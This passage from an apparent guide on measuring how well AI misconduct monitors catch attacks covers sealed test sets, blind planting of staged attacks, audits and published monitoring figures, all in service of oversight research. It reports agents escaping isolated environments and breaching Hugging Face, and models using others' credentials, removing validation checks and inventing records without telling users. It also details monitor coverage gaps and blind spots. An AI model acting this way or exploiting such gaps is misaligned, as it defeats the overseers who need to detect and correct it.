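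According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of wrong ideas this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the sealed set. Sets of planted cases are usually small, and noise large enough to protect 200 of them would probably hide the improvements a developer cares about. *The Generic Holdout* proposes a variant that gives only yes-or-no answers. A simpler version keeps a separate checking set for development, lets the team ask only whether recall on it is above, say, 80%, and allows five such questions per release. This slows the work, because a "no" doesn't tell the team whether it is close.

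The people who write the sealed cases should not have seen the monitor. People who know its instructions may write attacks that match them, which raises recall, or attacks that target its known gaps, which lowers recall. Outside writers will sometimes misread the scoring rules and produce cases that don't count, so the developer should expect to discard some. Attacks aimed at the monitor should go in a separate set.

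A sealed set also needs regular renewal, because each use reveals a little about it and attacks go out of date. At the earlier invented prices of $200 for an attack plan and $8 for a run, 40 new families with five cases each would cost $9,600. A company that releases a new monitor every three months would spend about $38,000 a year. To find out whether the monitor has improved, the company should run both the old and new versions on the new set, since one quarter's set may be harder than the last.

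### Repairing the monitor after the test

When a monitor misses 58 of 200 attacks, those misses are the best guide to what needs fixing. But once the team has read them, they can't be used to measure recall on unfamiliar attacks. If the repaired monitor catches 190 of the same 200, the repair worked on those cases, but the monitor may not catch 95% of new attacks. If the monitor is already in use on live agents, the company should still let the team study the misses, because an out-of-date recall figure is better than a dangerous gap left open.

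The developer can save some cases for a second test by unsealing only part of the set. With 40 sealed families of five cases each, the team could study the misses from 20 families, repair the monitor, and test it again on the other 20. In the first test, the team should see only an overall score for the 20 families that stay sealed. If recall on those families is around 71% in the second test, the interval would be 54–84%, compared with 59–81% for all 40. This is a modest loss of precision, and the team wouldn't need to build new cases for the second test.

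Until there is a new measurement, the company should publish the 71% with the version of the monitor it applies to and say that it has since changed the monitor. The new version is probably better, but in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring*, targeted fixes sometimes caused failures elsewhere, so the company shouldn't put a number on the improvement before testing it on closed families.

The unsealed cases remain useful as a regression test, which checks that a new version still catches what the previous one caught. The team can run them after every change because nobody will report the result as recall. If a revision fixes 12 misses but makes the monitor miss 9 attacks it used to catch, the team will find out the same day and can compare the two groups before deciding whether to keep the change.

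## Planting cases in the working system

A sealed test set measures how well a monitor does on the transcripts it is given. In live use, some transcripts may not reach the monitor. A logging program may crash halfway through a run, or a team may launch agents through a new tool that nobody has connected to the monitor. Later filters and tired reviewers can also lose cases that the monitor has flagged.

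The developer can measure these losses by planting cases in the working system. What a planted case tests depends on where it enters:

| Where the case enters | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A live agent carries out a staged attack during ordinary work | Logging, coverage, the monitor, later filters and reviewers |
| Someone adds a finished transcript to the stored logs | The monitor, later filters and reviewers |
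| Someone adds an alert to the reviewers' queue | Reviewers only |

Live attacks test the largest part of the system, but they are the most expensive and the riskiest. A few dozen are enough to expose a large gap in coverage. If a tenth of all runs never reach the monitor, 29 staged attacks assigned to runs at random have a 95% chance of including at least one unmonitored run. Planting finished transcripts is cheaper, and it is enough to measure another figure that GovAI wants companies to report, the share of synthetic attacks sent to human review that the reviewers escalate.

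### Running a blind injection

In a blind injection, the reviewers don't know which cases are planted. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, describe one at an urban hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted scan.

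An AI company might plant a case in which an agent copies a customer database to an outside server. The reviewers should know that the company plants cases and agree to it, as the radiologists did. Only two or three people should know which cases are planted and when they will arrive, and none of them should be a developer of the monitor.

Airport tests show how hard it is to keep this secret. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers tests in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had its local staff run these tests, then hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and TSA officials suspected that the local ones had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers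 the screeners would not recognise.

The company also has to make sure a staged attack can't do real damage. The database should contain invented customers, the "outside" server should belong to the company, and the agent's password should give access to nothing else. Someone who knows about the test should watch the run and be able to stop it.

Each planted case needs an identifier that looks like any other, and the testers should keep a private list of the test identifiers. Reviewers, monitors and agents must not have access to this list. Evans and colleagues gave their planted scans fictitious names and patient numbers, and kept the scans out of official reports. An AI company can use its list to withdraw all planted cases afterwards and to keep their transcripts out of the training data for later models.

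When a reviewer escalates a case, a program should check the list of planted cases before anyone shuts down a server or calls a customer. If the case is planted, the program records a catch and tells the reviewer. The radiologists likewise learned of a planted scan only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. The program should match the exact identifier, because if it matched by similarity, it might dismiss a real database theft as part of the test. If the list is unavailable, everyone should treat the case as real.

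Planted alerts must also stay out of the incident statistics. Otherwise, a company that has one real serious case a week and plants one every working day would report six a week. The monitor's precision would also look too high, because planted cases would count as true alarms.

### Weapons that exist only on the screen

Airports have the longest experience with blind injection. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the screener spots it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that US aviation officials were introducing it to keep screeners alert. Many countries now require it. In the US, screeners whose monthly score falls below a target must take remedial training.

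The TIP hit rate is recall on fictional weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's TIP images. After they corrected for the number of missed images in the sample, 34% looked unrealistic. Some had visible errors, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon where no attacker would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The unrealistic share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected into bags.

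Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would find real weapons. They still consider it suitable for comparing screeners, because those who do better on TIP also do better on a certification test. The realism ratings are uncertain, since screeners rarely see a real bomb.

Aviation researchers can run real weapons through screening machines. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned to directly compare screeners' hits and false alarms on real and fictional threats. AI companies have too few real attacks to make a similar comparison.

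TSA had also switched TIP off on some new X-ray machines because of software problems, and in 2013 nearly 14% of airports sent in no TIP results. Some of these airports had no flights for part of the year, but GAO found that TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. An AI company should therefore compare the number of results it receives with the number of cases it planted.

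Hit rates from different years can be hard to compare if the images have changed. TSA may substitute harder images for those that screeners nearly always catch, and it reassesses images they often miss. After analysing its data in 2017, TSA concluded that TIP was effective at keeping screeners vigilant but did not provide enough information to design their training.

### The low-prevalence effect

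People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

The hospital study found a similar difference among experts. The planted scans raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful with apparently real patients.

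Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. They moved left along the same ROC curve, with fewer false alarms and more misses. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

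All of this research is about searching images, whereas reviewers of AI transcripts read text and can take notes. A company should still assume that a test in which half of the alerts are bad will make its reviewers look better than they are, but it shouldn't assume that their misses will quadruple.

### How often to plant

Suppose a company's reviewers read 100 alerts a day, and a real serious case turns up once in five working days. Planting more cases produces a result sooner but makes the reviewers' work less typical:

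| Planted alerts | Share of alerts that are bad | Share of bad alerts that are planted | Working days to reach 100 planted alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | – | – |
| 1 a week | 0.4% | 50% | 500 |
| 1 a day | 1.2% | 83% | 100 |
| 10 a day | 9.3% | 98% | 10 |
| 100 a day | 50% | 99.8% | 1 |

Frequent planting can make reviewers more vigilant. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, they mixed 50 extra trials that always contained a target into 150 ordinary ones, and detection in the ordinary trials rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. In another experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra trials.

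If a company plants cases heavily for a week and then stops, the performance it measures will therefore be better than ordinary performance. If it always plants at the same rate, the extra vigilance is a real benefit, though perhaps only for the kinds of attack it plants. The benefit is also uncertain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped in earlier experiments but also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each scan.

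Too many planted cases could also make reviewers sceptical. At ten a day, 98% of the apparent database thefts a reviewer finds would be tests, so the reviewer might not hurry. EU regulators wanted both a minimum and a maximum planting rate for TIP, Agence Europe reported when the rules took effect in 2008.

One planted alert a day is a reasonable compromise for this company. After 100 days, if the reviewers have recognised 70 of the 100 planted alerts, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 60% to 78%. The hospital planted only 50 cancers in nine months, so the interval for its 30% miss rate is wider, from 19% to 44%.

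The company can test the monitor much faster than it can test the reviewers, because a monitor that scores each transcript separately isn't affected by how many bad ones came before. The company could plant 20 transcripts a day, let the monitor and the later filters process them all, send the reviewers one randomly chosen transcript from those that get through, and withdraw the rest. After 100 days it would have 2,000 results for the automated stages and 100 for the reviewers. Multiplying the automated stages' catch rate by the reviewers' catch rate gives the end-to-end recall for everything after logging, because the reviewers' cases are a random sample of those that got through.

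The timing of feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "nothing there" when they learned the right answer after every trial, probably because most of those answers confirmed that there was no target. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the extra trials and recommend giving it immediately, especially after a miss. That is good advice for raising vigilance, but a company that wants to measure ordinary performance should save the misses for a monthly summary, because each immediate correction reminds reviewers that there are bad cases to find.

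### Reading what nobody flagged

Blind injection tests the monitor only on the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought to plant. To look for other kinds, the company can have people read a random sample of transcripts the monitor didn't flag.

Suppose the monitor leaves ten million transcripts unflagged, and auditors read 10,000 of them and find none that are bad. By the rule of three, up to about 3 in 10,000 unflagged transcripts could still be bad, or about 3,000 in total. If the auditors had found one bad transcript, the best estimate of the total would be 1,000, with an interval from about 25 to 5,600.

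This result is very weak evidence about recall when misconduct is rare. If the monitor had caught 24 real cases in the same traffic, its recall could be anywhere from 0.8% (24 of 3,024) to 100%. To show that recall was at least 50%, reviewers would have to read 1.25 million transcripts and find no bad case. At 12 minutes per transcript, reading the 10,000 would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work, and reading 1.25 million would take 250,000 hours.

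The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every bad transcript they read. The company can check this by planting cases in the audit sample. If the auditors recognise 70% of them, and real cases are equally easy to recognise, the limit rises from 3,000 to about 4,300.

Auditors could concentrate on transcripts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. If they read 5,000 of the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and found nothing, the limit for that group would be 60 bad cases. But the other 5,000 readings would have to cover the remaining 9.9 million transcripts, and the limit there would be about 5,900 even if they found nothing. Concentrating the readings this way would help the company find misses it can learn from, but would give a looser upper limit on the total number of misses.

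The two methods make up for some of each other's gaps:

| Question | Blind injection | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system catch very rare kinds of attack? | Yes, if someone plants them | Almost no information |
| Is there misconduct that nobody thought of? | No information | Yes, if it is common enough |
| Are some runs missing from the logs? | Yes, with live attacks | No information |
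| Do filters or reviewers dismiss real cases? | Yes, for planted kinds | Only if auditors also sample dismissed alerts |
| How common is missed misconduct? | No direct information | An upper limit |

Neither method is much use against misconduct that is both extremely rare and unlike anything the company has imagined.

### When to repeat the tests

*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) defines a monitor's miss rate for a specific agent and monitor, both with fixed weights. When either changes, the old figure applies only to the earlier system. The new miss rate can be very different, as it was when Anwar and colleagues retrained an agent and left its monitor unchanged.

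Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What to repeat before relying on the old figures |
|---|---|
| New agent model | New attacks by that model, the offline test, the threshold on innocent traffic and a few live attacks |
| New monitor model, or a changed prompt for the monitor | The offline test with old and new versions on the same cases, and the threshold |
| Changed prompt or tools for the agent | A smaller set of new runs, then the full test if recall or false alarms have moved |
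| New kind of work | Planted cases and innocent transcripts from that work, and live attacks to check coverage |
| New logging software, filters or reviewers | Blind injections through the affected stages |

Small changes add up, so the company should also repeat the full test on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, even if nobody has reported a major change. A few staged runs each day can reveal a complete failure of the logs within hours.

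A decline among reviewers takes much longer to detect. If the share of bad alerts they catch fell from 70% to 50%, the company would need about 90 planted alerts before the fall and 90 after it for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At one alert each working day, collecting the second 90 would take more than four months. If a company is changing its review team and wants an answer sooner, it can plant alerts more often for a few weeks before and after the change, at the same rate in both periods so that any extra vigilance affects both results about equally.

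## Judging a published recall figure

A company that runs all these tests may publish a single result, such as "our monitor catches 95% of synthetic attacks". Seven questions help a reader decide what the figure is worth, and published results show how much each answer can matter:

| Question | How much the answer can matter |
|---|---|
| Which harms, and how grave? | Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, but 90.2% once the test included destructive deletions and data tampering |
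| Who wrote the cases? | A leading monitor's safety score was 27 points lower on refined human plans than on attacks devised by models |
| At what false-positive rate? | The detectors in *Agentic Commerce Bench* caught 26% of fraud with a budget of 1% and 69% with a budget of 20% |
| Counted at which stage? | Auto mode's quick check caught 93% of real overeager actions, but only 83% got caught by both checks |
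| Over how much of the traffic? | In an illustrative snapshot, only 720 of 10,000 actions reached Auto-review |
| On cases used for tuning? | A probe caught 99.5% of password-extraction attempts after training on similar ones and 79.4% without that training |
| With what interval? | The 83% for auto mode comes from 52 actions, so the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 91% |

Some gaps in a company's answers matter more than others. A recall figure means almost nothing without a false-positive rate. If the company gives the number of cases and catches, readers can compute a confidence interval, though it will be too narrow if many cases share a template. If the company doesn't say whether it tuned the monitor on the cases, it is safest to assume it did. If it doesn't address coverage or later stages, the figure is only an upper limit.

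*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), from Apollo Research, proposes a similar list of six claims for embedded evaluators to test. These evaluators are independent but work inside a company. The claims include that monitors cover every internal use of AI and that they would detect a rogue deployment, meaning AI agents running inside the company but outside its control. The seven questions leave out another of the claims, that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Developers often build monitors from their own models, so the planted cases should include attacks by the same model that does the monitoring.

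### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reports how often its offline monitors flag synthetic attacks. GovAI criticises this measure because later filters can discard the flags. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50, or one in 2,000. If the steps in between chose transcripts at random, a monitor with 95% recall would bring about 0.05% of bad cases to a person. Those steps presumably do far better than chance, but the flag rate alone doesn't show how much better.

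Anthropic has disclosed more about auto mode. It reports the kinds of harm, the number of cases, the result after each check and the false-positive rate, so readers can compute confidence intervals themselves. The 93% catch rate on Apollo Research's attacks needs more caution because Anthropic measured it after strengthening the monitor, which makes it closer to recall on familiar cases than on new ones.

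None of these figures carries over to Anthropic's offline monitoring, because auto mode judges single actions instead of finished transcripts.

### OpenAI's account of March 2026

OpenAI's first detailed account of monitoring its internal coding agents covered five months and tens of millions of transcripts. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor, by then built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read both the agents' actions and their reasoning after sessions ended.

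The results mentioned earlier (about 1,000 moderate alerts, none of the highest severity, and full agreement with employees' own reports) limit the false-positive rate but don't include recall on planted cases. The alerts came from at least ten million transcripts, so even if every one was false, the false-positive rate for moderate alerts can't have been much above 0.01%.

The monitor caught every case that employees reported, which is a recall of 100%, but the number of cases is not stated. If employees had reported 10 transcripts, the confidence interval would run from 72% to 100%. If they had reported 100, it would run from 96% to 100%. Either interval would apply only to the kind of misconduct that employees notice.

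### The four layers of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a larger system. It uses little computing power on most traffic and more on whatever looks suspicious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describe how the layers work:

| Layer | What it does |
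|---|---|
| 0 | Probes read the model's activations. OpenAI has tuned them to miss as little as possible, at the price of false alarms |
| 1 | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the agent's full history, and can run code in isolation |
| 3 | For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person |

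Internal Codex traffic and the training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to layer 1, where the reviewing model checks them at the end of every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checking this traffic at least every 30 minutes.

For the rest, OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes passed, because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. This sample catches few extra cases, since only one in 20 of the probes' misses falls into it. But it makes it possible to estimate the probes' recall on real misconduct without planting anything. If the later layers confirm x bad cases in the traffic the probes flagged and y in the 5% sample, then

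recall of the probes ≈ x / (x + 20y).

Suppose x is 90 and y is 2. The probes then missed an estimated 40 cases, so their recall is about 69%. Because the estimate depends on only two cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 145, which puts recall between 38% and 95%. The method also counts only misconduct that the later layers recognise. If every layer overlooks the same kind of sabotage, it appears in neither x nor y, and the recall estimate will be too high. Planted cases can reveal this shared blind spot, but only if someone thinks to include that kind of sabotage.

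OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, describes another source of cases, "auditor" agents that change a model's task and surroundings, watch how it responds and adapt their next attempt until it misbehaves. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. If an auditor changes only the circumstances and never asks for misconduct, the results should resemble natural misbehaviour more closely than hidden side tasks do, but they will still over-represent whatever the auditor tends to try. OpenAI checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain these failures, and plans to publish more results. In the post, it acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour but gives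 no recall figure.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluations in which its agents began their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It later ran the recorded behaviour through its current monitors. Diario TI reports that these would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check.

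OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after the attack, so the people who improved it knew about the incident. The replay is therefore a regression test. It shows that the agents' records contained enough evidence for an alert, and that the current system would probably notice a close repeat of the attack quickly. It can't show how often the system would catch a different attack. Even if they hadn't known about the incident, one catch in one attempt would give an interval of 21% to 100%.

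The number of agents also made an alert more likely. Suppose 100 agents had left the isolated environment in those 30 minutes, and the monitor had a 5% chance of flagging each one. If those chances were independent, the monitor would have raised at least one alert 99.4% of the time, but it would have missed a single agent behaving the same way 95% of the time. The replay is therefore evidence about the monitor's recall for groups of agents rather than individual agents.

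OpenAI could get stronger evidence from the same recording by testing the versions of its monitors that existed before July, since nobody could have designed those with the attack in mind. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI said that guardrails it uses in production would have detected the attack. If those guardrails already existed in that form before July, this result is better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than the October replay is.

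The September incident, in which an agent in training reached an external chatbot, is better evidence in one respect, because the monitors flagged it during live work without anyone having prepared them for that particular event. But OpenAI knows about the incident at least partly because the monitors caught it, so it can't be used to measure recall either. It makes the claim about response time more believable, because OpenAI stopped that run within three hours, far less than the 30 hours the replay allows.

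When Anthropic replayed three of its own incidents, described earlier, the monitor probably missed one. Three cases are too few to estimate a recall percentage, but the miss makes it less likely that Anthropic had tuned the monitor to those incidents, and it gave the company something to fix.

### GovAI's five recommendations

GovAI concluded that outsiders could not assess the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring from what they had published. It made five recommendations, and the companies have since acted on some of them:

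| Recommendation | Progress |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | Largely met by OpenAI, partly by Anthropic |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | No figure in OpenAI's December account |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | No figure in OpenAI's December account |
| Report the delay between an attack and its detection | Partly met by OpenAI, for individual incidents |
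| Make synthetic attacks resemble hypothetical real ones | Some progress, hard to verify from outside |

Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run (training through rewards), every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal Codex traffic. For somewhat weaker models, it covers "most" workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The claims of full coverage are specific enough for an outsider to check, but "most", which Anthropic also uses to describe its coverage of internal use, could mean 55% or 99%.

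The second and third recommendations would be the most informative for readers and the hardest to carry out. Anthropic, for example, would first have to test its human review more extensively. OpenAI has given detection times for the September incident and the replay, but two incidents can't show how long detection usually takes, or how long it would take in the slowest tenth of cases.

Replaying real incidents and using auditor agents both help with likeness, though neither settles it.

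GovAI's five recommendations don't include reporting a false-positive rate, an uncertainty interval or a statement about tuning. The last two omissions are more serious, because a company could meet all five recommendations with ten attacks that it had used to tune the monitor. The false-positive rate matters less if the company reports the share of attacks that reach its reviewers in the working system. The reviewers can read only so many transcripts, so the company can't inflate that share by flagging everything. But if the company measures the share in an offline test with a lower threshold, nothing limits the false alarms.

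### What outside evaluators measured

METR (2026) describes an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. He found weaknesses, wrote a 26-page report for the company and produced transcripts of covert attacks, which METR expects will help improve the monitors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had access to the company's code, documents and monitor instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They also found weaknesses and wrote a 61-page internal report.

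METR says that Anthropic has fixed some of the problems and that none severely undermined the main claims in its published risk report. OpenAI says it has fixed every problem that affected its production safeguards, though CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* notes that METR has not evaluated this claim. OpenAI also said the findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

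The exercise at Anthropic ended in a judgement rather than a measured rate. The evaluator expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought the chance of catching any individual attack was much lower. Both can be true because chances add up over repeated attacks. If a monitor catches 20% of attacks, and its successes are independent, it will catch at least one of ten attacks 89% of the time. This is reassuring if the company investigates thoroughly after the first catch, but less so if one attack can do irreversible harm or if the model keeps using a method that the monitor always misses.

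At OpenAI, the evaluators estimated how much traffic was eligible for monitoring, meaning that the monitor was set up to read it. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, gives two results:

| Route | Share eligible for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Internal Codex traffic | 99.2% |
| Internal agent traffic through the Responses API, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Roughly 75% to 94% |

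The Responses API is an interface through which programs call OpenAI's models. The evaluators said the second estimate was substantially uncertain in both directions. CNA applies the 75% to 94% range to OpenAI's internal agent traffic in general, without mentioning the route, so total coverage looks worse than the two estimates imply. If nine-tenths of the traffic went through Codex, about 97% to 99% of the total would be eligible. If only a tenth did, the range would be 77% to 95%.

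In March, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its internal coding traffic at under 0.1%. The evaluators' estimate for Codex leaves 0.8% unmonitored, at least eight times as much, although the two figures may define the traffic differently. Missing 0.8% of traffic would still hardly lower recall unless misconduct was concentrated there. The other route could lower recall substantially. If a monitor read 75% to 94% of all bad cases and caught 95% of those it read (an invented figure), it would flag 71% to 89% of the total.

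All these estimates describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI has extended its coverage since. They also measure only one of the things a reader needs to know, because a monitor can read a transcript and still miss the harm in it.

Outside evaluators may not be free to publish everything they learn. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators agreed to release only a broad summary, that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and that the evaluators could not disclose those redactions independently. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future exercises. METR followed a similar procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with the participating companies approving what non-public information it could disclose. An accurate summary may therefore still omit the number a reader most wants.

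### A model disclosure

A company may worry that an attacker, or a future model, could use a detailed disclosure to find where its monitoring is weakest. It can keep the attack plans and technical details private, publish the totals, and let an outside evaluator confirm them. The following example, in which every number is invented, shows how short such a disclosure can be.

| Item | Invented entry |
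|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the monitor, reading internal agents' actions and reasoning, unchanged since the test |
| Harms | Data theft, sabotaged code and disabled safeguards, all rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity |
| Cases | 300 planted transcripts from 60 attack families, 40 planned by people and 20 by models. Hidden tests confirmed the harm in each |
| Tuning | The monitor's team had never seen these families. Recall on familiar families was 94% |
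| False alarms | 0.1% of innocent transcripts, with the threshold set on 100,000 separate transcripts of real work |
| Monitor's recall | 222 of 300, or 74%. Interval 65% to 82%, allowing for similar cases |
| Recall by subtlety | Obvious 108 of 120 (90%), moderate 76 of 100 (76%), subtle 38 of 80 (48%) |
| Coverage | 99% of coding runs and 88% of other runs, or 96% overall |
| Later stages | Filters kept 80% of flagged cases. In a blind test, reviewers recognised 45 of 60, or 75% |
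| End-to-end recall | About 43%, if misconduct is spread across monitored and unmonitored runs in the same way as other traffic |
| Delay | Median of 12 minutes from the harmful action to the flag, and 3 hours to a reviewer's decision |
| Outside check | An independent evaluator reran the test and confirmed the counts, but did not test attacks by groups of agents |
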